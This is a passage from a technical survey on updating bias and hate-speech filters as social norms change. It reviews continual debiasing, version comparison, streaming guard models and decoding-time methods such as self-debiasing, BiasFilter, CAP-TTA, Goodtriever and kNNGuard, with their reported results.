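| FGM | 4.78 | 6.10 | 5.67 |
| ATC | 5.95 | 6.84 | 4.88 |
| CL | 5.81 | 6.12 | 4.36 |

Every technique did worse when training was sequential. Lin and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, but the gap is 0.59 even in the first row, where no debiasing was used, so some of the extra bias must come from training on the tweets in four separate portions. With PGD the gap is 1.53, and forgotten debiasing could explain more of it.

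Lin and colleagues then added replay and regularisation to the sequence, using the loss function

L = L_cls + α L_d + σ (L_g + L_s + L_task)

L_cls is the error in detecting hate, and L_d is the debiasing loss. L_g penalises changes in how the model represents general information, and L_s does the same for information specific to one bias. L_task trains the model to recognise which bias it is working on. The additions lowered the score for CL to 4.36, about as good as the best static result, but accuracy fell from 86.6% to 83.9%. They did not help PGD.

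A separate measure compares the bias on each attribute just after its own stage with the bias at the end of the sequence. On average it fell or stayed level for all five continual methods that Lin and colleagues report, so by that measure none of them forgot its earlier debiasing. (Plain sequential training is not among the five.)

HateDebias tests classifiers on biases that arrive in sequence, but it contains no norm change. The hate labels stay fixed, the researchers made up the order of arrival, and software guessed the Twitter users' age, gender and ethnicity from their profile pictures. HateDebias's replay rule could do harm after a norm change. The rule stores the earlier tweets whose recorded labels have the lowest probability under the classifier. Once a classifier had begun to learn a new standard, it would assign low probabilities to many of the outdated labels, and replay would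 keep training it on them.

### Whether newer text is enough

An operator might hope to update the standard just by training the underlying language model on recent text, since labels are expensive and new text is nearly free. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) made an early case for updating models continually. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text that included 2018 and 2019, then tested both on documents from those two years. The model trained on older text had up to 16% higher perplexity, and the gap was larger for later documents. A model with 60% more parameters became outdated just as fast.

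The researchers then gave the older model a few training steps on new documents as they arrived. On one news collection, this lowered perplexity only from 22.45 to 22.17 overall, but from 110 to 66 on words that were new or had suddenly become common. Changing only the model's "bias terms", which are constants added inside each layer and are unrelated to social bias, worked about as well. These terms made up 198,000 of the model's 287 million parameters. The updated model became worse at predicting older text.

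The older model was bad at predicting terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter". Lazaridou and colleagues argue that a model trained before 2020 might describe such movements in outdated, biased language. They also warn that new text can introduce new prejudice. Because their experiments measured word prediction, the results support continual updating as a remedy for language change but leave open whether it also works for changing norms.

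Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data*, measured bias in a series of models that had received further training on recent tweets every three months from 2020 to 2022. They used two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which test how often a model gives a stereotypical sentence a higher probability than its opposite. A score of 50 is neutral. The overall scores hardly moved, with standard deviations of 1.4 on CrowS-Pairs and 1.1 on StereoSet, but some categories varied more. On CrowS-Pairs, the standard deviation was 5.8 for race and skin colour, 5.4 for sexual orientation and 5.3 for religion. On StereoSet, the score for religion rose from 51 to 63, so training on newer tweets made that bias worse.

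The overall StereoSet score was also stable over a much longer period than two years. When Zhou and colleagues tested models trained on American text from 1810 to 2000, its standard deviation was only 1.1. Since Garg and colleagues found large changes in stereotypes within the twentieth century alone, the overall score is probably insensitive to such changes, perhaps because rises in some categories cancel out falls in others. The two benchmarks also give different results for race, which was among the steadiest categories on StereoSet.

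None of these scores measures what readers consider biased. Newer text carries some information about norms, because people argue online about which words are offensive, and a model can learn from those arguments. But it also contains plenty of the disputed language. If the developer rebuilds her filter on a 2026 language model but keeps her 2012 labels, the new model will supply the newer meaning of "gammon", while the old labels will still train the filter to treat "a homosexual" as acceptable.

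### Which training stage sets a model's values

Chatbot developers have to decide at which stage of training to introduce a new standard. After the initial training on huge amounts of text, they usually fine-tune the model on example replies, then train it to favour the better reply in each of many pairs, which is called preference optimisation. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed through both stages. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

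Fine-tuning quickly changed the stances the models expressed. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a machine-written collection, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models largely copied the stances in their training examples, since 72% of the relevant WildChat replies were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The people who compiled these collections wanted to teach models to follow instructions and probably gave little thought to immigration.

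Preference optimisation on two popular datasets changed the models' expressed values much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, which fits most of their figures, although one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the small drift to the datasets, where the preferred and rejected replies mostly differ in style and length and express similar values.

To test this, they built 9,453 pairs of replies, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive reply was preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO, which penalises distance from the fine-tuned model, left it unchanged. When the opposing reply was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

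A team that wants its chatbot to give men and women the same career advice should therefore start with the fine-tuning examples. If it uses preference pairs, the two replies in each pair should differ on that point and as little as possible otherwise. However, an opinion on immigration differs from a judgement about whether a sentence is biased, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a guard model's judgements.

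### Comparing versions and releasing one

An updated filter can have a better average and still fail on texts that the old one handled correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each such failure a negative flip and measure the rate as

NFR = P(new version wrong | old version right)

Suppose the old filter is right on 900 of 1,000 control texts and the new one on 920. The new filter may have corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or corrected 60 and introduced 40. In the second case, the new filter is wrong on 40 of the 900 texts the old one got right, a negative flip rate of 4.4%. If most of those 40 texts concern one small group, the update has made the filter worse for that group. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips on more than 60% of examples in some language model updates, and more of them when the new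 version was only slightly better.

After a norm change, the developer has to score both versions of the filter against the new labels. Otherwise every intended change in verdict will count as a negative flip. It also helps to report results separately for the texts that the new rule affects and for the rest. Changed verdicts among the rest are side effects, and somebody should read those texts before the release.

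Sheng and Lu looked for signs that predict negative flips, such as low confidence or a large shift in output probabilities. No single sign worked best across the updates and tasks they tried. They also demonstrated a fallback that sends risky inputs to the old model. In a bias filter, this would be reasonable for texts whose labels the new rule doesn't change, but it would restore the old standard for the rest.

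If the results are acceptable, the developer chooses a threshold for the new scores and gives the release a version number. The number should cover the weights, threshold, guide and exact set of labels, since changing any of them can alter a verdict. She should publish a short list of the changes, which Perspective's users often did not get. She should also keep the old version ready to run so that she can return to it within minutes, although this would also restore the old treatment of "a homosexual".

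Working offline lets her find a bad rule before it affects any user. A colleague can also review the changed verdicts, and anyone with the stored files can later reproduce the filter that blocked a particular post. The drawback is delay. If the guide takes five days, relabelling four, training one and the comparison four, the new version arrives after two weeks. In the earlier example of an ordinary word that suddenly became an insult, losses ran at $2,000 a day, so they would reach $28,000 by the release, more than the $20,000 cost of the update. A faster training method would save at most one of the fourteen days.

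## Detecting and correcting bias during generation

An offline update can take two weeks, but a check during generation takes effect within a fraction of a second. The check can stop a biased reply before the user has read it, or make the model write a different one. However, it still applies the standard its developers gave it, even if that standard is old.

### Reading an unfinished reply

After a chatbot has written t tokens of a reply, an online detector has the user's prompt x and the opening of the reply, r₁ to r_t, and estimates

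p_t = P(biased | x, r₁, …, r_t)

The opening of a reply is often ambiguous. A reply that begins "Many people think women are bad drivers" may go on to agree, or to cite accident figures that show the opposite. A detector that acts immediately will block some rebuttals, but waiting for more text will sometimes let the user read a stereotype before the detector intervenes.

Detectors can run after every token, after every sentence or at fixed intervals. *C-SafeGen* (2026) runs one whenever the model completes a claim. Frequent checks catch bias sooner, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 15% of the harmless replies that it checks 16 times. In practice the figure would be lower, because each check rereads the same opening and the errors overlap.

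When a score crosses the threshold, the system can stop the reply, adjust the model's weights before it continues, or go back and sample a new passage, as *C-SafeGen* does. Other systems have no threshold and lower the probability of suspect words at every step.

### Streaming guard models

A streaming guard is a model that checks a reply while another model writes it. A recent open guard from Astroware AI scores every token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) recommends stopping the reply when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher limit catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches replies that gradually become harmful.

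Their first version had learned to classify replies from the user's prompt alone. In its training data, 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token, so the prompt was usually enough to predict the label. On pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. A bias filter with this fault would block a careful answer to a question about a stereotype because of the question.

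Lenin and colleagues then trained the guard on 106,043 more replies. Half were safe, and about half of the unsafe ones turned harmful partway through. Averaging the weights of the old and new versions raised F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100. This is about as good as the best guards that read complete replies, and 2.6 points better than the best earlier streaming guard. The check takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when one high-end graphics processor handles 64 replies at once.

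*SentGuard* provides better evidence on how quickly guards react. Its system holds back each sentence until the guard has cleared it, while the chatbot writes the next one. The table averages results over five benchmarks. In this test, the two guards built for whole replies had to judge unfinished ones.

| Guard | Built to read | Unsafe replies caught within two sentences | Safe replies wrongly flagged at some point |
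|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | Sentence by sentence | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | Token by token | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | Whole replies | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | Whole replies | 80.1% | 22.3% |

When all the guards read complete replies, SentGuard had an average F1 of 88.7, against 88.5 for Qwen3Guard and 88.3 for WildGuard. But SentGuard's developers built one of the five benchmarks along with the training data. On the other four, SentGuard averaged 86.2, Qwen3Guard 86.8 and WildGuard 86.5. Early detection therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly.

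Checking sentences while the chatbot keeps writing also adds little delay. Each check takes about 36 milliseconds, which is usually less than the chatbot takes to write another sentence, so only the last check delays the reply. In a simulation with 16 checks per reply, pausing the chatbot for each one would have added 576 milliseconds.

These results cover safety in general, including weapons and self-harm, so they are only weak evidence about politely worded stereotypes. Both guards read text, while *PGuard* (2026) describes one that reads the chatbot's internal representations, which requires the operator to have access to them.

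### Self-debiasing: lowering the probability of biased words

Stopping a reply leaves the user without an answer, so many researchers have tried to change what the model writes. In an early method from Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, the model itself serves as the detector. At each step it predicts the next word twice. One prediction uses the text so far, x. The other uses the same text with a line in front, such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". Any word w that becomes more likely after this description d is suspect:

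Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | d, x)

The method leaves a word's probability unchanged if Δ is zero or positive, and multiplies it by e^(λΔ) if Δ is negative. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add to 1. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.10 normally and 0.16 after the description. Δ is −0.06, so with λ = 50 the multiplier is e^(−3), or about 0.05, and the word's probability falls to about 0.005 before rescaling. To suppress several kinds of language at once, the method uses the lowest Δ from any of the descriptions.

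Schick and colleagues give two reasons against simply telling the model that the following text is not racist. Language models of the time handled negation badly, and such a sentence would lead a human reader to expect something related to racism.

The method was tested on GPT2-XL with 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. Perspective scored the continuations. The table gives the share of continuations with an identity attack and the average share for six attributes, including threats and profanity. Perplexity on ordinary text measures the method's side effects.

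| Version of GPT2-XL | Identity attack | Average of six attributes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 18.2% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 13.0% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 9.3% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 6.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| 403 banned words | 14.3% | 27.2% | – |

Human raters confirmed the direction of the effect. On 100 of the prompts, they found identity attacks in 19.3% of the ordinary continuations and 9.0% of those with λ = 100, and rated the latter slightly more fluent.

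Results on stereotypes were less consistent. On CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 is neutral, self-debiasing lowered the language model RoBERTa's score from 65.5 to 58.8. But bias on sexual orientation rose in all three models tested, from 67.9 to 77.4 in BERT-base. Schick and colleagues suggest that the test pairs partly explain this. In one pair, the first sentence is that you can't trust gay guys, and the second is the same claim about straight guys. Both sentences discriminate, so a description of discrimination may not separate them.

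### BiasFilter: choosing among longer passages

Self-debiasing needs the probability of every possible next word, which many commercial models do not reveal. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFilter*, describe a method that needs only the text. In their main test, it works as follows:

1. The chatbot writes up to eight candidate passages of 128 tokens.
2. A separate reward model scores the candidates, and the filter keeps the best four.
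3. The chatbot extends those four, again producing up to eight candidates, and the filter repeats the selection until the replies reach 512 tokens.
4. The user receives the reply with the highest final score.

The score for a reply y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = sum over k of w_k × log [ π(y_k | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_k | x, earlier tokens) ]

Here π is a language model trained to favour fair replies, π_ref is the reference version without that training, and y_k is the k-th token. A token raises the score if the fairness training made it more likely. The weight w_k gets smaller as the reply gets longer.

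To train the reward model, Cheng and colleagues collected 30,000 replies to prompts about religion, gender, age and race, and had GPT-4 score each reply for stereotyping. They paired the most and least biased replies to each prompt and kept the pairs with clearly different scores. After people checked these, 4,195 pairs remained.

The next table gives bias scores before and after filtering, where lower is better.

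| Chatbot and task | Age | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, continuing a text | 18.0 → 10.8 | 15.8 → 9.3 | 18.3 → 12.4 | 14.0 → 9.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, conversation | 19.4 → 19.1 | 12.0 → 9.8 | 20.4 → 17.1 | 16.4 → 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, continuing a text | 19.6 → 15.5 | 16.8 → 13.4 | 22.7 → 17.4 | 18.7 → 19.3 |
| GPT-4o, continuing a text | 16.8 → 14.3 | 10.4 → 6.7 | 13.9 → 12.1 | 11.6 → 8.4 |

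GPT-4 also assigned these scores, so they partly measure how well the reward model learned to agree with GPT-4. A separate classifier, which rates how favourably a text portrays a group, gives some independent support. Its ratings of Llama 3's text improved in seven of the eight comparisons.

Choosing among candidates can't help much when all of them are biased. In a test of longer conversations, Qwen 2.5 14B gave biased replies in 98.8% of the conversations that demanded a fixed answer format, and BiasFilter lowered that rate only to 93.3%.

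The method also takes a lot of computation. With eight candidates at every step, the chatbot writes up to 4,096 tokens to deliver 512. The user may have to wait for the whole reply, because any of the four surviving versions could still be chosen at the end. Scoring more often gives the reward model more influence but takes more time, and Cheng and colleagues found the best balance when scoring about every 128 tokens.

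### Process-reward debiasing: criticising single words

A process reward model scores each step of a task, whereas an ordinary reward model may score only the finished result. Ur Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, treats each word as a step. GPT-4o-mini acts as the judge and gives every proposed word a fairness score and a fluency score between 0 and 1. The system combines them as

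score = α × fairness + (1 − α) × fluency

Ur Raheem compared three ways of using a judge. In Best-of-N, the chatbot proposes several words and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. In the Sequential scheme, the judge explains what is wrong with any word whose fairness score is below 0.8, and the chatbot proposes another. In the Constitutional scheme, the chatbot checks its own word against eight written principles, such as a rule against stereotypes about gender roles.

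In the main test, models filled one blank in each of 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences. The table gives average fairness scores for two of the four models.

| Scheme | GPT-4o-mini, English | GPT-4o-mini, Urdu | Llama 3.2 3B, English | Llama 3.2 3B, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Best-of-N | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Sequential | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
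| Constitutional | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Best-of-N failed with small models because their candidates were nearly identical. The Sequential scheme tells the chatbot what to avoid, which probably explains much of its advantage. However, the same judge wrote the criticisms and graded the results, and no human raters checked the scores.

Correcting bias was harder in longer text. Ur Raheem had the models write 20 words after each of ten English prompts, but did not repeat this test in Urdu. The Sequential and Constitutional schemes raised GPT-4o-mini's fairness score from 0.46 to about 0.65, but word-by-word correction made the smaller models much less fluent.

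One prompt describes nurses turning to look at a new lead surgeon. The judge gave the continuation with "him" a fairness score of 0.30 and those with "her" or "them" 1.00. Since a surgeon may well be a man, these scores reflect a rule that fair text should avoid the stereotypical pronoun. A chatbot that wrote "her" for every surgeon would score well with this judge, even though its replies as a whole would treat men and women unequally.

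Most words have nothing to do with bias, so Ur Raheem added a gate called Bias Guard. After proposing a word, the chatbot answers yes or no to whether the word could reinforce a stereotype in that context. Only a yes starts the full scheme. If φ is the share of words that get a yes and c is the number of extra chatbot runs each of them needs, then

average chatbot runs per word = 2 + φc

This stays close to 2 when φ is small. The gate fired on 13% of words from GPT-4o-mini but on 95.5% of those from Gemma 3, where it saved almost nothing.

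Even with GPT-4o-mini, the overhead of about 2× excludes the judge runs. Without the gate, the Sequential scheme needed 1.08 chatbot runs and 1.15 judge runs per word, or 2.23 in all. With the gate, it needed 2.21 and 0.51, or 2.72 in all. The gate therefore saves compute in this scheme only if a judge run takes more than about 1.8 times as much compute as a chatbot run. The scheme also reduced bias less with the gate than without it.

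### CAP-TTA: updating an adapter during a story

Unlike the methods so far, which don't change the chatbot's weights, CAP-TTA changes a small LoRA adapter while the model is writing. Shen, Ying and colleagues designed it for stories whose prompts differ from those that developers used for debiasing (*Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, 2026).

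The model writes a story in four segments of 128 tokens. After each segment, three toxicity classifiers score the text. If their average, b, exceeds a threshold (0.3 in the standard setup), the system updates the adapter's parameters φ with a few stored texts that it treats as safe. Each update has ten steps of the form

φ_new = φ_old − η P g

The gradient g is the direction in which the safe texts become less likely, so subtracting it makes them more likely. η is the step size. P gives each parameter its own multiplier:

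P_i = 1 / (I_i + δ)

I_i, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's output is to parameter i, and δ is a small constant. The update therefore changes sensitive parameters less. Shen and colleagues calculate P in advance, so even the first steps are a reasonable size. The flagged segment stays in the story, and the update affects only the text after it. The adapter returns to its starting values before the next prompt.

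The CAP-TTA tests used the model Qwen3 4B and 300 prompts with high toxicity scores. Three other classifiers measured bias, with lower scores being better. The self-correction model in the table reasons about its answer before giving it.

| System | Bias | Fluency | Segments that triggered an update | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.452 | 0.298 | – | – |
| Self-correction | 0.437 | 0.262 | – | – |
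| CAP-TTA, standard setting | 0.443 | 0.307 | 26% | 0.84 s |
| CAP-TTA, stronger setting | 0.437 | 0.293 | 78% | 0.40 s |
| CAP-TTA, update after every segment | 0.456 | 0.303 | 100% | 0.99 s |

Two ordinary training methods took 5.3 and 5.7 seconds per update, so the precomputed P saves a lot of time. Generating a whole story still took about 10 seconds, compared with 6.6 for the unmodified model. In the stronger setting, CAP-TTA matched the bias score of self-correction and was 12% more fluent. It was slightly less fluent than the unmodified model.

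The evidence that CAP-TTA reduces bias is thin. Shen and colleagues report a "marginally significant" reduction, with p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They tested the version that updates after every segment, and measured the reduction as its change in one stereotype score between the first two segments minus the unmodified model's change. Averaged over the whole story, this version scored slightly worse than the unmodified model on the same measure, at 0.362 against 0.359. Human raters found 2 of 20 CAP-TTA stories biased, compared with 3 of 20 from each of the other two systems.

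### Detection of bias against different groups

All these corrections depend on detecting bias. In *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined 12 English datasets containing 46,781 texts, about 70% of them biased. The biases concern nine characteristics, such as race, disability and age. They gave some models written instructions, with or without worked examples, and fine-tuned others on part of the data. The fourth column shows how much more bias a detector missed for the characteristic it handled worst than for the one it handled best.

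| Detector | Harmless texts wrongly flagged | Biased texts missed | Largest gap in misses | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, no examples | 18.4% | 44.0% | 51 points | 305 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples | 55.7% | 4.6% | 27 points | 591 ms |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, ten examples | 55.2% | 7.5% | 20 points | 630 ms |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 22.5% | 4.7% | 21 points | 102 ms |

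The much smaller fine-tuned DeBERTa produced far fewer false alarms than the large general models and ran several times faster. Bias about nationality and physical appearance was consistently harder to detect. Texts about two characteristics at once also caused problems, and DeBERTa's miss rate for texts that targeted both gender and race differed by up to 31 percentage points from its rate for texts that targeted only one.

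Llama Guard 3 detected open hostility well but stereotypes poorly. With ten examples, its F1 was 92 out of 100 on statements against LGBTQ people but still below 1 on three sets of sentences that link jobs to a gender. A chatbot that relied on it would probably miss the assumption that a surgeon is a man.

### False alarms when bias is rare

A benchmark in which 70% of the texts are biased makes detectors look better than they would in service. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are biased. A detector that catches 80% of the biased replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag

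0.80 × 5,000 + 0.01 × 995,000 = 4,000 + 9,950 = 13,950 replies

Only 4,000 of these, or 29%, are biased. None of the detectors in the benchmark comes near a false alarm rate of 1%. At DeBERTa's rates, the system would flag about 229,000 replies, of which only 2% would be biased. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the harmless texts in the benchmark are deliberately difficult, such as sentences that mention a stereotype to reject it.

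How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does next. If it stops every flagged reply, 9,950 users lose a harmless answer. If it samples another passage, most of them may only notice a short delay. The operator could also have a slower detector recheck the 13,950 flagged replies. If that detector confirmed 90% of the biased ones and 10% of the harmless ones, 4,595 would remain, and 78% of those would be biased. (This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes.)

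### Fast checks and old standards

Suppose readers become stricter, and 3,000 of the replies they used to accept now count as biased. The detector flagged 1% of acceptable replies under the old standard, so it flagged about 30 of these. Its output is unchanged, with the same 13,950 flags, but it now catches only about 4,030 of 8,000 biased replies, or 50% instead of 80%.

Any fixed scorer has this limit. It can respond to prompts that nobody anticipated because it scores each new text, but it still applies its old standard. The table shows what an operator would have to change in each method.

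| Method | Where the standard is stored | What has to change after a norm change |
|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing | A written description, and what the model has learned about its words | The description, and perhaps the model |
| BiasFilter | A reward model trained on GPT-4's scores | The preference pairs and the reward model |
| Process-reward debiasing | The judge, its instructions and any written principles | The instructions or principles, and perhaps the judge |
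| CAP-TTA | Three toxicity classifiers and a store of safe texts | The classifiers, and possibly the safe texts |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Weights trained on labels for 46 written policies | The labels and the weights |

CAP-TTA is the most surprising case because it learns while it runs. If its classifiers give a score of 0.1 to a story that calls a character "a homosexual", the model does not update. Lowering the threshold makes the system update more often but does not give it a newer standard. When Shen and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.2, 87% of segments triggered an update, yet the bias score was 0.456, no better than the unmodified model's. They criticise static debiasing because ideas of bias vary between periods and cultures, but their own classifiers are static.

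Self-debiasing and the process-reward method are partial exceptions, since an operator can edit their written instructions without retraining anything. The wording affects the result, and in tests by Schick and colleagues, single keywords such as "racist" and "hateful" reduced unwanted language less than full descriptions did. But an instruction to avoid "disrespectful" terms won't help with "a homosexual" if the model learned from text in which the noun was respectable, so the operator would have to name the term. Filters that read a written policy are better suited to such edits, as is Goodtriever, which looks up stored examples as the model writes. Some other filters learn from users.

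None of these studies compared a method's results with human labels from before and after a norm change. The conclusion that online detection alone does not adapt to changing norms is therefore based on how the methods work, and nobody has measured how quickly the methods fall behind.

A separate scorer makes the offline update easier. Cheng and colleagues used one reward model with chatbots from several companies, including GPT-4o, so an operator could retrain the reward model without changing the chatbots. Someone would still have to collect new judgements first. If the judge is a commercial model, as in Ur Raheem's experiments, the operator also needs a control set to detect unannounced changes the supplier makes to the model.

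## Changing the standard while the system runs: stored examples and written policies

A check during generation is fast, but if its standard is stored in trained weights, operators have to retrain it whenever norms change. Some filters avoid this by keeping the standard outside the weights, either as examples that the system looks up or as a written policy that a guard model reads. When an operator edits the examples or the policy, the filter uses the new version on the next text it receives, but its verdicts may not change as the operator intended.

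### Goodtriever: two stores of examples

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *GOODTRIEVER*, attached two stores of online comments to a language model, one toxic and one non-toxic. Each comment supplies many entries. For every position in the comment, the store holds an embedding of the text up to that point, along with the word that came next. When the model is about to choose a word, Goodtriever does the following:

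1. It takes the embedding of the text written so far.
2. It finds the 1,024 entries in each store whose embeddings are closest.
3. It turns the next words of those entries into probabilities, giving more weight to closer entries.
4. It adjusts the language model's own probabilities using those from the two stores.

The last step uses the formula

p(w) ∝ p_LM(w) × ( p⁺(w) / p⁻(w) )^α

Here p_LM is the language model's probability for the word w, p⁺ comes from the non-toxic store, p⁻ comes from the toxic store, and α sets how strongly the stores affect the final probability. A word becomes less likely if it is more typical of toxic comments than of non-toxic ones in similar contexts.

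Suppose a chatbot is describing a library's "queer reading group", and the language model gives "queer" a probability of 0.10. The stores contain old comments in which the word is mostly an insult, so p⁺ is 0.02 and p⁻ is 0.08. With α = 2, the result is

0.10 × (0.02 / 0.08)² = 0.10 × 0.0625 = 0.00625

before the system rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The chatbot will now rarely use the word. If the operator relabels the friendly uses of "queer" and moves them to the non-toxic store, p⁺ and p⁻ might both become 0.05. Their ratio is then 1, and the word returns to 0.10. Nobody has changed the model's weights.

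As with retraining, new entries are not enough if old ones contradict them. If the British developer adds posts that use "a homosexual" to the toxic store but leaves similar old posts in the non-toxic one, the ratio may end up near 1, which would leave the phrase about as likely as it was without the stores.

Pozzobon and colleagues tested Goodtriever on GPT2-large with 10,000 harmless prompts. The model generated 25 continuations of each, and they averaged the highest Perspective toxicity score per prompt. Goodtriever lowered this average from 0.39 to 0.22. An older method, DExperts, reached 0.21 by using two extra language models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. Goodtriever took 77% longer than the unmodified model to generate a continuation, while DExperts took 212% longer.

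The full stores held about 264,000 toxic and 1.16 million non-toxic comments, but stores with less than a tenth as much text also scored 0.22. When Perspective, rather than people, labelled the small stores, the score fell to 0.18. Perspective also graded the output, so the score may have improved only because the labels and the grades came from the same source.

### New topics and new languages

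To test how Goodtriever adapts, Pozzobon and colleagues added toxic comments on five subjects, one subject at a time, with 1,284 to 2,389 comments on each. They compared it with two versions of DExperts, one that continued training on each new subject and one that retrained from scratch on all the subjects so far. The table gives the average of the highest toxicity scores (lower is better) after the last step.

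| Subject of the prompts | Unmodified GPT2-large | DExperts, continued training | Goodtriever | DExperts, retrained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Muslims | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Race | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Christians | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

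Goodtriever performed nearly as well as full retraining without training anything. Continued training performed worst, which the researchers attribute to catastrophic forgetting. Adding an entry to a store avoids this problem because it leaves the existing entries unchanged.

The test shows that the stores can take in new subjects. It is only weak evidence that they can handle changes in language or norms, because the steps differed in subject, not date, and no stored comment's label changed. Pozzobon and colleagues point out that an operator can correct or remove entries without retraining. That follows from the design, but they did not measure how such edits affect the output.

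They also did not check whether the method increases bias against marginalised groups, which it may do. The most typical words in the toxic comments about Muslims were "muslim", "muslims" and "islam". The researchers kept the non-toxic store fixed as they added such comments, so p⁻ may have risen for the names of the groups as well as for the insults. A chatbot could then score well by not mentioning Muslims at all. An operator who adds abusive comments about a group should probably also add ordinary comments about that group to the non-toxic store.

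*From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine languages. With original comments in six widely used languages, Goodtriever reduced the toxicity score by 38% and DExperts by 28%. With the same English comments translated into every language, Goodtriever's advantage was larger in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, where it reduced the score by 31% and DExperts by about 12%. But when each language received translations of different comments, DExperts' reduction in those three languages rose to 43%. Which method works better therefore depends on the data available.

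Changing the order in which the researchers added languages altered Goodtriever's score in each language by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.10 for DExperts. At every step they had to rebuild the index that Goodtriever uses to search its stores, so a large edit may not take effect instantly.

Translation is a doubtful way to build a store of examples for detecting bias. The translated comments kept the labels people had given the English originals, so a Korean store built this way applies an English-speaking standard to Korean. Perspective also gave most translated toxic comments lower toxicity scores than the originals, which suggests some of the offence was lost in translation.

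### kNNGuard: a filter with 100 examples

Goodtriever's stores are too big for anyone to read through. A more recent system, kNNGuard, uses only 50 examples of allowed text and 50 of rejected text. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, describes how it works and where it fails. It runs a new text through a language model and records the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that the model computes internally, at nine layers. At each layer it finds the 13 stored examples with the most similar hidden states. The score for the layer is

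s = sum of wᵢyᵢ / sum of wᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for a rejected example and 0 for an allowed one, and wᵢ is larger for closer examples. The system averages the layers, giving more weight to those that separate the two classes well, and combines the result with a similar score from a separate embedding model.

If all 13 neighbours are equally close and three of them are rejected examples, s is 3/13, or 0.23. Relabelling four of the allowed neighbours as rejected raises it to 7/13, or 0.54, which would cross a threshold of 0.5. An operator can therefore reverse a verdict in minutes. However, each score draws on 13% of the collection, so those four examples will probably also be neighbours of texts unrelated to the changed norm.

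Ronchetti tested the system on texts of different lengths, using two small language models. The score based on hidden states had an average AUC of 0.742 on texts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 on texts of more than 1,000 (0.5 is chance). Hidden states shift as a text gets longer, so those of a long text are no longer close to those of short examples of the same kind. With the separate embedding score added, the AUC fell less, from about 0.78 to 0.72.

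A second collection of 100 long examples raised the combined score on long texts to 0.886. Scoring the text at every 256th token raised the hidden-state score further, from 0.722 with the long examples to 0.828. Ronchetti did not change any labels, but the results suggest that correcting a one-line example might have little effect on how the filter scores the same stereotype in a three-page reply, so the operator should correct examples of each length.

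### One reply under two versions of a rule

A written policy can cover cases for which nobody has stored an example. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The museum's founder, a homosexual, left his paintings to the city." In March, the operator's policy tells a policy-reading filter to flag text that insults or demeans people because of their sexual orientation. The sentence contains no insult, so it should pass. In June, the operator adds a line:

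*Flag "homosexual" as a noun for a person, except in quotations or discussions of the word.*

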